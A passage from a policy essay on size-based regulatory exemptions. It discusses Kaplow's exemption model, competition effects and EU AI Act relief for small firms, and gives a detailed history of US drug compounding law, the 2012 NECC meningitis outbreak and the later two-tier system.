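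The result holds only under certain circumstances. Bradford quotes Brock and Evans's warning that tiering "preserves inefficient small businesses whose operation decreases social welfare". They also expected some larger firms to become inefficiently small to qualify for lighter treatment.

### Kaplow's model

The break-even test treats the number of users as fixed, but an exemption changes which firms exist and how large they choose to be. Kaplow (2017) models these responses in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*.

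The model makes the following assumptions:

- Firms differ in how efficiently they produce. The government can see each firm's output but not its efficiency. (In Brock and Evans's model, the government can see what type of firm it is dealing with.)
- Customers pay a constant price, and each extra unit costs a firm more to produce than the last.
- Each unit of output harms outsiders. The harm is h_N without regulation and h_R with it. Regulation reduces the harm but does not remove it, so h_N is larger than h_R, which is itself above zero.
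- Complying adds a fixed cost and a cost per unit.
- A firm is exempt if its output is at or below a threshold T.

The most efficient firms then produce more than T and comply. Less efficient firms hold their output at exactly T to remain exempt, and the least efficient produce less than T, as they would have anyway. Some of the exempt firms could not survive if they had to comply.

If the government raises T slightly, a firm that was indifferent between complying at a larger output x and shrinking to T will now shrink. It will produce less, but each unit will be more harmful, so the total harm it causes may rise or fall as it changes from h_R × x to h_N × T.

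For example, a regulated chatbot with 3 million users and $1 of remaining harm per user would cause $3 million of harm. Shrinking to a threshold of 2 million users would free it from regulation. Total harm would then fall to $2.4 million if unregulated harm is $1.20 per user, but rise to $4 million if it is $2 per user.

Meanwhile, the firms that were already holding their output at T expand a little. Each extra unit is worth its price, minus the cost of producing it, minus h_N. This can also be positive or negative. Putting the two effects together, the gain from a small increase in T is:

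(firms that shrink) × (h_R × x − h_N × T) + (sum over firms held at T of price − marginal cost − h_N)

If the best threshold lies in the middle and some firms above it comply, this expression must equal zero at that threshold. The threshold should go up when the expression is positive and down when it is negative.

Surprisingly, the expression does not include compliance costs, because they cancel out for the firm on the margin, which is indifferent between complying and shrinking to avoid the duties. If complying would cost this firm $1 million, shrinking must also cost it $1 million in lost profit. When it shrinks, society saves $1 million of testing but loses $1 million worth of service, so only the change in harm remains. Compliance costs can still raise or lower the best threshold indirectly, because they determine which firm is on the margin.

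Kaplow's main result is therefore that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a larger exemption, and that the best exemption may be none, however high those costs are. Suppose each user of an unregulated chatbot suffers $50 of harm, the provider makes $5 per user, and regulation would remove nearly all the harm. Society then loses $45 for each user an exempt provider serves. If the provider cannot afford to comply, its closure leaves society better off.

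This conflicts with Bradford less than it seems to, because Bradford also says that the cost in the formula should be that of the firm's cheapest response to the rule, which may be to close or merge. In one example, five small firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule whose benefit is 90 per firm, so an exemption looks right. But if they merged for 50, the combined firm could comply for 350, bringing the total cost to 400, which is less than the total benefit of 450. The remaining disagreement is over how often exempt firms are worth keeping in their current form, which depends on how harmful they are.

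The model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that harm falls on outsiders, whereas a chatbot often harms the person using it. Kaplow suggests, as a very rough first approximation, treating whatever harm customers underestimate as though it fell on outsiders. That seems fair for teenagers who don't know what a companion chatbot may say to them. The model also makes harm proportional to output, which leaves out theft, and it sets aside any benefit small firms bring to competition.

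The predictions also depend on what is being taxed or regulated. In *Tax Policy and the Missing Middle*, Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011) find that it may be best to exempt a sizeable number of firms from a tax on output, even though some firms shrink to the cutoff to qualify. A tax mostly transfers money, so society loses little by exempting a small firm, whereas exempting the same firm from a safety rule may lead to someone being injured.

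### Effects on competition

Uniform duties can protect large companies from smaller competitors. *Measuring the Impact of Regulation on Small Firms* (2014) cites research finding that regulation reduced the number of firms in an industry and raised barriers to entry. In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards used nearly five decades of American data and found that small firms seem to find it harder to cope when regulation grows. Brock and Evans's 1986 study found that average establishment size grew considerably in the industries with the strictest enforcement.

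In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, from the venture capital firm a16z, Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the firm, describes AI companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. Writing an impact report is a major project for them, while Google or Meta can hire "an army of lawyers". The small companies may delay a product or avoid a regulated market.

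a16z invests in these startups, so it has an obvious interest in lighter rules. But in its own account, Appenzeller says that a couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, and a $1 million duty would take less than 1% of that. Such a company is shorter of people and time than of money, so a duty that it can pay an outside firm to carry out may hurt it less than one that occupies its researchers for a month.

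Exemptions, on the other hand, can draw activity towards firms that take less care. Kaplow cites evidence that American air-quality rules helped shift production to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this shift made the air worse. Lawsuits may not make up for the missing regulation, because a small firm can cause more damage than it can pay for, which gives it an advantage over a careful competitor with assets to lose. Kaplow also cites a study that found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries exposed to liability.

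Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) suggests that big business may be better for the environment, even as concern grows that it undermines competition.

AI activity could also shift towards less careful firms. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) looks at companies and individuals who modify somebody else's model. Further training can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and sometimes by accident. For one set of techniques that improve a model's abilities, the further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. There are also many of these developers. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. If only the original developer has duties, a customer who dislikes the safeguards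 can look for a small firm that has removed them.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification caused concrete harm, but they note that the link is hard to prove, so it is unclear how often this happens. They would put most of the burden on the original developer, who can spread a fixed cost over many users, and reserve targeted duties for modifiers who can raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach may protect competition better than a uniform rule, but the original developer cannot foresee every modification.

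### Lighter duties for smaller firms

A law can also keep a duty but reduce its fixed cost. In the break-even table, cutting the cost from $1 million to $100,000 makes the duty worthwhile for providers a tenth of the size. This works only if the cheaper version prevents about as much harm as the full one.

In 1995 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, gave examples of lighter duties for small firms. Firms with ten or fewer employees could tell their workers how to get out in an emergency instead of writing a plan. Small grain elevators could check for dust by eye every day instead of installing monitoring equipment. The agency added that safety was just as important to workers in small firms. The exemption from written plans is a good one because telling ten people where the exits are probably works as well as handing them a document. It is harder to think of a cheap substitute for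 testing whether a chatbot responds properly to a suicidal user.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and at most €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. They can submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. The Act also caps their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while the cap for large companies is the higher of the two. The safety requirements for the system itself still apply.

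In November 2025, as part of its "digital omnibus" package, the European Commission proposed extending this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the first category but have fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets. Because the proposal would amend the Act, it needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, before these companies could rely on it.

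Both categories measure the size of the firm and ignore its number of users. That makes some sense for paperwork, since staff and turnover indicate fairly well how easily a company can absorb a fixed cost. But they don't show how much harm its product could do, as Character.AI's small staff and millions of users suggest. Reducing such a company's paperwork does little harm, but the same definition would be a bad basis for deciding who has to test for severe harms.

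## How drug law exempted small-batch compounding, and the 2012 outbreak

American drug law excused pharmacists who compound medicines from the two most expensive duties of a drug company: proving to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective, and meeting federal manufacturing standards. Legislators and officials assumed compounding would stay small, but they mostly did not say how small. In 2012 a Massachusetts company with a pharmacy licence shipped over 17,000 doses of an injected steroid from contaminated batches to clinics across the country, and dozens of patients died.

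### What compounding is for

Some patients need a medicine that nobody manufactures. *The Case for Clarifying FDA Authority* (2013), a staff report from the Senate's health (HELP) committee, gives the example of an infant who needs an antibiotic normally made as a pill, which a pharmacist can turn into a liquid. Other patients are allergic to an ingredient in the standard product, or need a dose that no company sells.

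The usual duties are poorly suited to a medicine made for one patient. *Safety of Compounded Medications*, an editorial from 2025, describes FDA approval as a process meant to ensure that drugs are safe and effective for large-scale use. Approval depends on clinical trials, and nobody can run a trial of a medicine that only one person will take. Even if a trial were possible, its cost would fall on that one patient, which is the most extreme case of the fixed-cost problem (N = 1).

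Manufacturing standards have a similar difficulty. A manufacturer checks that a batch is sterile by taking some units and waiting, usually for two weeks, to see whether anything grows. The test destroys those units, so testing a batch of one would use up the medicine.

States still imposed duties on compounders. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*, a review of medicines prepared for children, explains that state boards of pharmacy regulate compounding and that most states require pharmacies to follow written standards, including USP 797 for sterile drugs. But in 2011 some states had not yet adopted the sterile standard.

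### A limit on size without a number

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, read literally, covers compounded medicines like any other new drug. For about fifty years the FDA chose not to apply it that way and left compounding to the states. Lawyers call this *enforcement discretion*, meaning that the duty remains in the statute but the agency does not enforce it against a certain group.

By the early 1990s the FDA was worried that some pharmacies were manufacturing drugs and calling it compounding. In 1992 it published a guide to the warning signs, which included commercial-scale equipment, copies of drugs already on the market, and "inordinate amounts" made ahead of prescriptions or sent to other states. The guide gave no figure for an inordinate amount.

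Congress wrote much of this into law in 1997, as section 503A of the Act. A compounder who met its conditions needed no FDA approval, did not have to follow federal manufacturing standards, and could leave full directions for use off the label. Several of the conditions tried to keep compounding small:

| Subject | Condition in section 503A | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | Each drug must be for an identified patient with a prescription | None on the number of patients |
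| Stock made in advance | "Limited quantities", based on past orders | None |
| Copies of drugs on the market | Not "regularly or in inordinate amounts" | None; the government was to define the term |
| Sales to other states | At most 5% of the pharmacy's prescription orders, unless its state had an agreement with the FDA about "inordinate amounts" | 5% |
| Advertising | No promotion of a particular compounded drug | None |

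The law's only numerical limit was on the share of orders a pharmacy could send out of state, 5 percent, so it did not cap the pharmacy's size. A pharmacy that filled 400 orders a year could send 20 out of state, and one that filled a million could send 50,000. A pharmacy that sold only within Texas could grow to any size without reaching the limit.

The prescription requirement probably did the most to limit pharmacies' growth, because collecting a name for every dose is tedious and a hospital ordering stock has no names to give. But it limited growth only through inconvenience. State licences set no exact limit either. According to Maragakis, Chaiwarith and colleagues (2009), in *Sphingomonas paucimobilis Bloodstream Infections Associated with Contaminated Intravenous Fentanyl*, the licences allowed pharmacies to combine "reasonable quantities" of ingredients for an individual patient,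 and some pharmacies had begun supplying hospitals nationally.

A group of pharmacies challenged the advertising ban as a restriction on free speech, and in April 2002 the Supreme Court agreed with them, five to four, in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center*. The government had defended the ban as a way to limit scale, arguing that a pharmacy that advertises a particular drug is probably making it on a large scale or intends to. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied for the majority that Congress could have limited scale without restricting speech. Section 503A did not cap how much of a compounded drug a pharmacy could sell, and she wrote that Congress could have set such a cap by volume, number of prescriptions, revenue or profit.

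The Court did not decide whether the rest of the section was still valid. The federal appeals court for the western states had already held that the whole section was invalid along with the advertising ban. In 2008 the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that the rest was still valid. Massachusetts is in neither region, so pharmacies and officials there could not be sure which view applied. In May 2002 the FDA published new guidance, which again listed factors but set no threshold. The Senate HELP Committee found that ten years later the agency still needed to make a rule defining "inordinate amounts".

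### Why compounders grew

Meanwhile, demand led pharmacies towards mass production. In *U.S. Compounding Pharmacy-related Outbreaks, 2001–2013*, a review from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Shehab, Brown and colleagues trace this to several causes. Hospitals found sterile preparation increasingly complex and outsourced it, and at least two-thirds came to rely on outside pharmacies. Shortages of manufactured drugs tripled between 2007 and 2012. Doctors also wanted versions that manufacturers did not sell, such as preservative-free steroids for injection near the spine.

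Price mattered too. Eye doctors could pay $2,023 for a dose of a drug approved for a common cause of blindness, or $55 for a similar cancer drug that a pharmacy had divided into small syringes. Most of that gap reflects the two drugs' own prices. Still, skipping approval and manufacturing standards lowers a company's fixed costs, and the company keeps this advantage as it grows. In Kaplow's model, firms hold their output down to remain exempt. Compounders had little reason to do so, because nobody had defined where the exemption ended.

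By 2013 the Senate HELP Committee estimated that dozens of large compounders, and possibly hundreds, were making big batches of high-risk drugs for national sale. That estimate is imprecise, and the Congressional Research Service's *Compounded Drugs* notes a lack of public information on how many drugs compounders made and how many businesses were in the market.

### The New England Compounding Center

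The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, caused the 2012 outbreak. The Senate HELP Committee's *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012), also a staff report, gives the fullest account of the company's early history. NECC received a special pharmacy licence in June 1998. The licence let it compound drugs without running an ordinary pharmacy, but state law required every dose to be prescribed for an individual patient.

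Ten months later, in April 1999, the state pharmacy board filed a complaint because NECC was sending doctors blank prescription forms along with its advertisements. The board settled it with a private letter.

In March 2002 a doctor told the FDA that as many as five patients had fallen ill after injections of an NECC steroid. When inspectors arrived, NECC had no records for the batch, and Barry Cadden, the pharmacist who ran the company, claimed that NECC had never made it. That August the FDA heard about at least two patients in hospital with meningitis-like symptoms who had received NECC's methylprednisolone acetate, the steroid that would cause the 2012 outbreak. FDA laboratories found bacteria in 5 of 16 unused vials from the same place.

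Cadden told the inspectors that NECC had doubled its floor space and planned to expand sales from 13 states to all 50. In February 2003 officials from the FDA and the state board met to discuss whether NECC was a manufacturer or a compounder. They concluded that the findings "supported a compounding role", so the FDA deferred to the state. The FDA recommended that Massachusetts stop production until NECC could make its drugs reliably, and that the FDA itself seek a court order if the state would not act.

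Neither happened. The board did not propose a public reprimand and three years' probation until September 2004. NECC's lawyer objected that publicity would bring investigations in other states, with "devastating" costs. In January 2006 the two sides settled on an outside inspection and a suspended, confidential probation. The inspectors found holes in four of the eight gloves they observed and noted that staff were not required to wash their hands. After NECC made changes, they judged it largely compliant. Six days later, a jury convicted the inspection firm's chief executive and its head of compliance of fraud in an unrelated case. The board closed its file in June 2006. A month later it licensed Ameridose, a much larger company with the same owners.

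NECC also had a way around the prescription requirement. In April 2004 a health worker in Wisconsin complained that the company had invited a customer to order a cream under a staff member's name. NECC's representative reportedly said that other institutions had used a nurse's name. When state inspectors asked about false names, Cadden blamed the doctors who had supplied them. The board's staff recommended another private letter.

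The FDA investigated again in September 2004, over a dye used in eye surgery, and sent a warning letter in December 2006. The letter covered drugs sold without prescriptions, the use of staff names, and large-scale production of standardised drugs. NECC disputed it. The FDA replied in October 2008, threatening seizure or a court order and promising to check in a future inspection, but it did not go back until the outbreak. In 2011 Colorado ordered NECC to stop supplying its hospitals in bulk, and in July 2012 Colorado inspectors sent Massachusetts a complaint with photographs showing that the practice had continued. The complaint stayed in the inbox of the Massachusetts board's director.

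By then NECC held licences to ship to at least 45 states. Between May 21 and August 10, 2012, it made three batches of methylprednisolone acetate contaminated with fungus. A sample the company sent from one batch passed sterility testing, but the FDA later found microbes in all 50 vials it tested from that batch. NECC's own monitoring had detected excessive bacteria or mould on its premises 61 times since January.

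Staes, Jacobs and colleagues report in *Description of outbreaks of healthcare associated infections related to compounding pharmacies, 2000-2012* that about 17,600 doses went to 76 facilities in 23 states and that about 14,000 patients received injections. A doctor in Tennessee raised the alarm in September 2012 after seeing one patient with a very rare fungal meningitis.

By mid-November 2012, the count had reached 461 infections and 32 deaths, and it kept rising. Shehab and colleagues give the CDC's figure as at least 751 cases and at least 64 deaths in 20 states. Some of those deaths may have had other causes, because the CDC switched during the outbreak to counting every death among people who met its case definition. In 2021, federal prosecutors in Boston put the number of patients harmed at 793, more than 100 of whom had died by then.

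### Was the law or its enforcement to blame?

Within weeks of the outbreak, members of Congress disagreed about its cause. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2014), the record of a November 2012 hearing, contains all the main explanations.

One explanation is that the FDA lacked clear legal authority. Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Congress had limited the agency's power over compounders in 1997 and that the Supreme Court's decision had then left it unsure what power it still had. The Senate HELP Committee leaned towards this view in 2013, though it also criticised the agency. Pharmacies often challenged the FDA in court, and conflicting rulings made each new case harder to bring.

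Franck's, a Florida compounding pharmacy, is a good example of what the FDA feared. The agency took Franck's to court over medicines for animals, and in 2011 a federal judge ruled against the agency. The following year, contaminated eye products from Franck's infected 33 people in two outbreaks. *Fungal Endophthalmitis Associated with Compounded Products* calls the two together the largest reported of their kind. An FDA investigation found fungus growing in the pharmacy's clean room.

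Republicans on the House committee mostly blamed the FDA for not using the powers it had. Joe Barton of Texas said that "you can take a regulator to a problem, but you can't make it regulate". Fred Upton, the chairman, noted that NECC was a 30-minute drive from an FDA office. The committee's Republican staff expanded on this argument in an April 2013 report, *FDA's Oversight of NECC and Ameridose*, whose subtitle refers to "missed opportunities".

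There is strong evidence that the FDA already had the power to act against NECC. Even the Senate HELP Committee, in its 2012 report, accepted that nobody disputed the FDA's general power to act against unapproved, mislabelled or adulterated drugs. If section 503A was entirely invalid, compounders had lost an exemption and the FDA kept its powers under the rest of the Act. The consumer group Public Citizen describes NECC's conduct as illegal manufacturing under the guise of compounding. The FDA did use its powers elsewhere, sending at least 46 warning letters to compounders between 2004 and 2010.

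Ameridose is a useful comparison because it had registered with the FDA as a manufacturer, so the agency knew it made drugs in bulk. Inspectors found in 2008 that Ameridose shipped products without waiting for sterility results, and the FDA drafted a warning letter. Its lawyers tentatively cleared the letter in March 2009 but spent months on concerns about a single sentence. By September the inspection was more than a year old, so the agency decided the letter was stale and never sent it. Doubt about the law after *Western States* may have made the lawyers cautious, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole delay.

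The third explanation, that the state board was too weak, seems the most damaging in the case of NECC. Massachusetts had licensed the company, required a prescription for each dose and could revoke the licence, all independently of section 503A. The committee's hearing record mentions at least 12 complaints to the board about NECC or Cadden. Cadden also sat on a state task force on compounding rules, and a pharmacist who appears to have worked for NECC joined the board in 2004, though she recused herself from the company's case.

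State oversight also had a structural weakness, because most of the people NECC could hurt lived outside Massachusetts, where it was based, and Colorado could protect only its own hospitals. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, compared this to a tragedy of the commons, in which neither of two agencies does a job they share.

On balance, officials could have stopped NECC under existing law, and the state had the clearest means of doing so. NECC had broken the condition that was supposed to keep it small, so it was not lawfully exempt. The gap in the law still mattered because it left so much dependent on someone choosing to act. Manufacturers have to register and expect regular inspections, whereas federal inspectors visited compounders mainly after a complaint. The Senate HELP Committee concluded that the guidance the FDA was preparing in 2012 would not have changed this.

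A numerical threshold might have helped most in February 2003, when officials had to decide how to classify NECC. With a limit on, say, doses shipped per year, they could have counted doses instead of debating the "role" of a company that was about to expand nationwide. The choice of unit would have mattered, because a count of prescriptions would have included invented patients and made NECC look like a busy pharmacy, while shipped vials are harder to disguise.

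### Were small compounders safe?

Small pharmacies had also caused infections, so the exemption's problems went beyond NECC outgrowing it. Staes and colleagues reviewed 850 citations in a search of the medical literature and the FDA and CDC websites for infections that investigators had traced to compounders outside hospitals. They found 11 outbreaks between 2000 and NECC's, with 207 cases and 17 deaths. About 8% of those patients died, compared with about 7% with NECC's cases included.

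The amounts involved were sometimes tiny:

| Year | Drug | Amount made | Cases (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Flush for intravenous lines | About 35 doses for two patients | 2 (0) |
| 2001 | Steroid injection | 60 vials | 11 (3) |
| 2011 | Eye injection | 65 syringes | 12 (0) |
| 2005 | Dye for eye surgery | 100 syringes | 6 (0) |
| 2005 | Magnesium sulphate | 240 bags per batch | 19 (1) |
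| 2002 | Steroid injection | About 1,000 vials | 6 (1) |
| 2012 | NECC's steroid injection | About 17,600 doses | 751 (64) |

The 60 vials came from Doc's Pharmacy, a community pharmacy in California. Drug Topics' *Fatal meningitis linked to compounding by Calif. pharmacy* reported that the pharmacy made the steroid because the manufacturer had production problems. A technician left out the last sterilisation step for one batch. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *The Dangers Of Pharmacy Compounding* (2001), 38 people were known to have received the drug. Eleven of them were infected, a rate of 29%, compared with roughly 5% of the 14,000 people who received NECC's injections. The two batches contained different organisms, so this doesn't prove that the smaller pharmacy was more careless, but patients had no reason to feel safer with the smaller supplier.

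The table also suggests that batch size matters more directly than company size. The magnesium sulphate came from PharMEDium, which supplied over 1,800 hospitals, but each batch was only 240 bags. NECC's three batches averaged almost 6,000 doses. A mistake in one batch can harm only the people who receive it. The closest equivalent to batch size in AI is probably the number of people who use the same version of a model, whichever company's name is on the product.

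Shehab and colleagues' findings are a partial defence of small compounders. The researchers found 19 outbreaks between 2001 and 2013, with 2 to 751 cases each, and linked almost all of them to drugs made without individual prescriptions rather than to traditional compounding for one named patient.

If a pharmacist contaminates one bottle and one patient falls ill, the case is unlikely to appear in a list of outbreaks, because there is no cluster for a hospital to notice. Ten of the 12 outbreaks in the review by Staes and colleagues were discovered because several patients turned up at the same hospital or clinic. Large distributors can also escape notice, since their victims may be scattered across many hospitals with one or two in each, so it is hard to tell whether the records understate the harm from small compounders or large distributors more.

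Product tests avoid some of this bias because they do not depend on anyone falling ill. The FDA bought compounded drugs online in 2001 and collected more on unannounced visits to pharmacies in 2006. According to the Senate HELP Committee, 10 of 29 samples failed in the first survey and 12 of 36 in the second, mostly because they contained too much or too little of the active ingredient. Fewer than 2% of more than 3,000 samples from manufacturers had failed. The surveys were small, and 12 failures in 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%, but even 20% is ten times the manufacturers' rate. Although the results are not broken down by pharmacy size, they suggest that poor quality was common among compounders and not limited to a few very large ones.

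So staying small probably limited the size of compounders' outbreaks more than it made their medicine safer. The case for watching large compounders most closely is still strong, because one of them, NECC, accounts for about 70% of both the 1,076 illnesses and the 90 deaths that Pew Charitable Trusts (2015) linked to compounding errors since 2001.

Manufacturing standards do not remove the danger of scale either. When a company puts the same part in every bottle it sells, even a low failure rate can cause a large outbreak. *Microbiological Contamination of Medicinal Products* describes an American outbreak in 1970 and 1971 in which a new cap liner let bacteria into intravenous bottles made by Abbott Laboratories, a conventional manufacturer. The bottles caused an estimated 2,000 to 8,000 bloodstream infections, and about a tenth of the patients died during the infection or soon after.

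The law could have based duties on procedure instead of volume. Shehab and colleagues had information about the procedure in 16 of their 19 outbreaks. In 11 of these, the pharmacy had made a sterile drug from non-sterile ingredients, so it had to kill every microbe instead of just keeping microbes out. Both NECC and Doc's Pharmacy worked this way. A duty on anyone using this procedure to verify sterilisation would have applied to both. A volume threshold high enough to spare ordinary pharmacies would have covered NECC but not the 60 vials from Doc's Pharmacy.

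## What two tiers of compounding have done since 2013

Congress responded to the 2012 outbreak with the Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013. The act kept the exemption for pharmacists who prepare medicines for individual patients and added a stricter tier for compounders that want to sell in bulk. No production figure separates the tiers, and a company enters the stricter one only if it chooses to, so the law only resembles a scaled rule.

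### Duties in each tier

By deleting the advertising ban that the Supreme Court had struck down, the Act settled that the rest of section 503A applied nationwide. It also added section 503B, which created the *outsourcing facility*. The table draws mainly on *Compounding 101* (Markwordt, 2026), a presentation by an FDA lawyer.

| Subject | Section 503A pharmacy | Section 503B outsourcing facility |
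|---|---|---|
| FDA registration | Generally none | Yes, by the company's choice |
| Prescriptions | One for each identified patient | Optional |
| FDA approval of each drug | Exempt | Exempt |
| Federal manufacturing standards | Exempt | Must comply |
| Inspection | Mainly by the state, with varying frequency and depth | By the FDA, on a schedule based on risk |
| Reports of harm to patients | No federal duty; state rules vary | Must report to the FDA |
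| Copies of approved drugs | Not "regularly or in inordinate amounts" | None, except during shortages |
| Active ingredients | Include any ingredient of an approved drug | Mostly limited to a short FDA list and drugs in shortage |

Compounders in either tier can sell a drug without first showing the FDA that it is safe and effective. Outsourcing facilities must meet manufacturing standards that the other tier is exempt from, and in return they can sell a hospital a thousand syringes without prescriptions for individual patients.

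The law defines an outsourcing facility as a site at one address that compounds sterile drugs, "has elected to register" and complies with section 503B. It sets no minimum quantity. In a progress report on the Act, the FDA (2017) noted that some outsourcing facilities made batches of 100,000 units and others made fewer than 10.

Congress had considered dividing the tiers by production volume. Jungman (2018), who helped negotiate the law as a Senate staff member, explained in *Testimony of Elizabeth Jungman, The Pew Charitable Trusts* that such a line would have been too hard to enforce. The prescription requirement was clearer: "you have a patient name on the pill bottle, or you don't". An inspector can check a label in seconds, but a production count relies on the company's own records.

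Calling registration "voluntary" is slightly misleading, because a compounder that sells in bulk without registering loses all its exemptions, and its products count as unapproved new drugs. Its lawful options are to sell only by prescription, register, or seek full approval like any other manufacturer. In practice, it can also sell in bulk without registering and risk being caught.

### Who registered, and what inspectors found

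Few compounders have registered as outsourcing facilities. There were 22 in January 2014, 67 in November 2016 and 96 in June 2026. Markwordt puts the number of compounders operating under section 503A at "many thousands".

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in 2016. *GAO Report Highlights Ongoing Challenges in Oversight of Drug Compounders* (Mezher, 2016) reports that the FDA had inspected 59 of the 91 facilities that had registered. Many companies had withdrawn their registration before the agency scheduled an inspection, and others were not yet operating. Outsourcing facilities must also report every six months how many units they make, but 40 of 59 had failed to send some or all of their reports. FDA officials told the auditors they had no good data on how much compounding took place elsewhere or who did it.

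By November 2016 the FDA had inspected compounders of both kinds more than 350 times, issued over 130 warning letters and overseen about 100 recalls. It found insanitary conditions at most of the sterile compounders it inspected. One site had dog beds near a sterile room, and staff elsewhere used coffee filters to remove particles or toaster ovens to sterilise equipment. About a third of the inspections followed a specific concern, such as a report of contamination or injury, so the inspected sites were probably worse than average.

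The same report describes many unregistered compounders producing on a large scale without prescriptions. When inspectors returned after a warning, they often found the company still wasn't complying.

Public Citizen had predicted this in 2014, arguing that registration fees would mostly pay for overseeing registered companies and that Congress had provided no extra money to find unregistered ones. The group also objected to the new tier because it legalised mass production without approval. It would have preferred large compounders to follow all the rules for manufacturers, but the FDA had argued that this could disrupt hospital supplies.

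Two companies illustrate Public Citizen's doubts about quality. Nephron Pharmaceuticals, whose owner had been a compounding pharmacist, needed six years to get its first generic drug approved. It eventually hired more than 70 compliance and quality-control staff for six drugs. Leiter's, a compounding pharmacy in California, advertised a new facility that would meet federal standards and open within six months. At the time, it had two quality-control staff and planned to make over 10,000 products.

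Supporters of the law could point to changes in the states. According to Jungman, by 2018, 39 states and the District of Columbia had barred ordinary pharmacies from making sterile stock without prescriptions, and 43 states required either the national standards for sterile compounding or similarly strong ones. The largest incident on Pew's list from 2014 to 2017 harmed 43 people, far fewer than in 2012.

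That last comparison is weak evidence for the law. Outbreaks as large as the one in 2012 are rare, so four years without another would be likely even without the law. The list is also incomplete, since only 13 of the 43 states that answered a 2015 survey required sterile compounding pharmacies to report serious harm. The FDA's inspections, however, support Public Citizen's warning about unregistered companies fairly directly.

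The numbers may be low partly because compounders are unsure what joining would cost. Jungman reported that the FDA planned to apply manufacturing standards flexibly, so that compounders of different sizes could register. But the FDA's *Regulatory Policy Information*, a list of its compounding policies through April 2026, includes only a revised draft of the guidance on those standards, from January 2020.

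### A percentage test for "inordinate amounts"

Section 503A's 5% limit on out-of-state orders, enacted in 1997, applies only in states that have not signed an agreement with the FDA about "inordinate amounts". The FDA had to write the standard agreement and define the term, and it tried to define the term numerically.

That took more than twenty years. The ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Wellness Pharmacy, Inc. v. Becerra* (2021) traces the successive versions:

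- The 1999 draft set the line at 20% of all the pharmacy's prescriptions and required states to act against pharmacies that reached it. Deliveries within 50 miles did not count. The FDA received more than 6,000 comments, then dropped the project in 2002 after the Supreme Court's decision.
- The 2015 draft raised the line to 30% and left out medicines that patients collected in person.
- The 2018 draft set it at 50% of the pharmacy's *compounded* orders. States no longer had to act against a pharmacy above the line. They only had to collect information and report it to the FDA.
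- The final agreement, in October 2020, kept the 50% test and the reporting duty.

The FDA changed the denominator because the old calculation disadvantaged specialist pharmacies that made nothing but compounded drugs. The effect is easiest to see with three invented pharmacies:

| Pharmacy | Compounded orders shipped out of state | 5% limit | 2015 draft (30%) | 2020 agreement (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
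| Small specialist near a state border: 1,000 orders, all compounded | 600 | Over | Over | Over |
| Large general pharmacy: 1 million orders, 40,000 compounded | 40,000 | Within | Within | Over |
| Large specialist in Texas: 1 million orders, all compounded | 450,000 | Over | Over | Within |

The small pharmacy exceeds every limit, while each large one stays within at least one. The Texas pharmacy ships 750 times as many orders out of state as the small one, but Texas would not have to report it under the 2020 agreement. The original limit and the later tests all depend on where a pharmacy's customers live, and none of them caps its size.

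Compounders disliked the agreement for other reasons. In *FDA’s flawed memorandum of understanding on interstate shipments*, the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding complained that the agreement put states "between a rock and a hard place", because they had to either take on investigating and reporting or hold their pharmacies to 5%.

Seven pharmacies sued on the day the FDA announced the final version of the agreement. They argued, among other things, that filling a prescription for a named patient was not "distribution", which would have left very little for the test to count. In September 2021 the judge ruled for them on procedural grounds. Federal law requires an agency to study how a new rule would affect small businesses, or to certify that it would have no significant effect on them, and the FDA had done neither. The agreement was meant to single out large shippers, but it had to go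 back to the FDA to address its effect on small ones. The first row of the table suggests that it was reasonable to ask about that effect.

In February 2022 the FDA suspended the agreement and told the court that writing a formal regulation might take "several years", according to the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *FDA concedes in compounding MOU case* (2022). The FDA's *Memorandum of Understanding Addressing Certain Distributions of Compounded Drugs* explains that in October 2022 the agency also postponed enforcement of the 5% limit, which has been law since 1997, until the regulation takes effect. The agency's policy list through April 2026 contains no such regulation, and the FDA still does not enforce the limit.

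### Compounded weight-loss drugs

Compounding of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, tested both tiers on a far larger scale than any NECC product reached. The main ones are semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Demand exceeded supply, and the FDA put both drugs on its shortage list in 2022.

A shortage listing relaxes the rules for both tiers. A drug in shortage generally does not count as commercially available, so the usual limit on copies does not apply to 503A pharmacies. Outsourcing facilities may make copies of the drug from bulk ingredients. Telehealth companies, whose doctors prescribe online, connected compounders to customers across the country. In late 2024 an industry group told the FDA that pharmacies were filling more than 200,000 prescriptions a month for copies of Wegovy, according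 to the American Action Forum's *The Drug Compounding Policy Standoff*.

The FDA removed tirzepatide from its drug shortage list in October 2024, reconsidered under pressure from litigation, and confirmed its decision on December 19. It declared the semaglutide shortage over on February 21, 2025. Compounders had a limited period to wind down.

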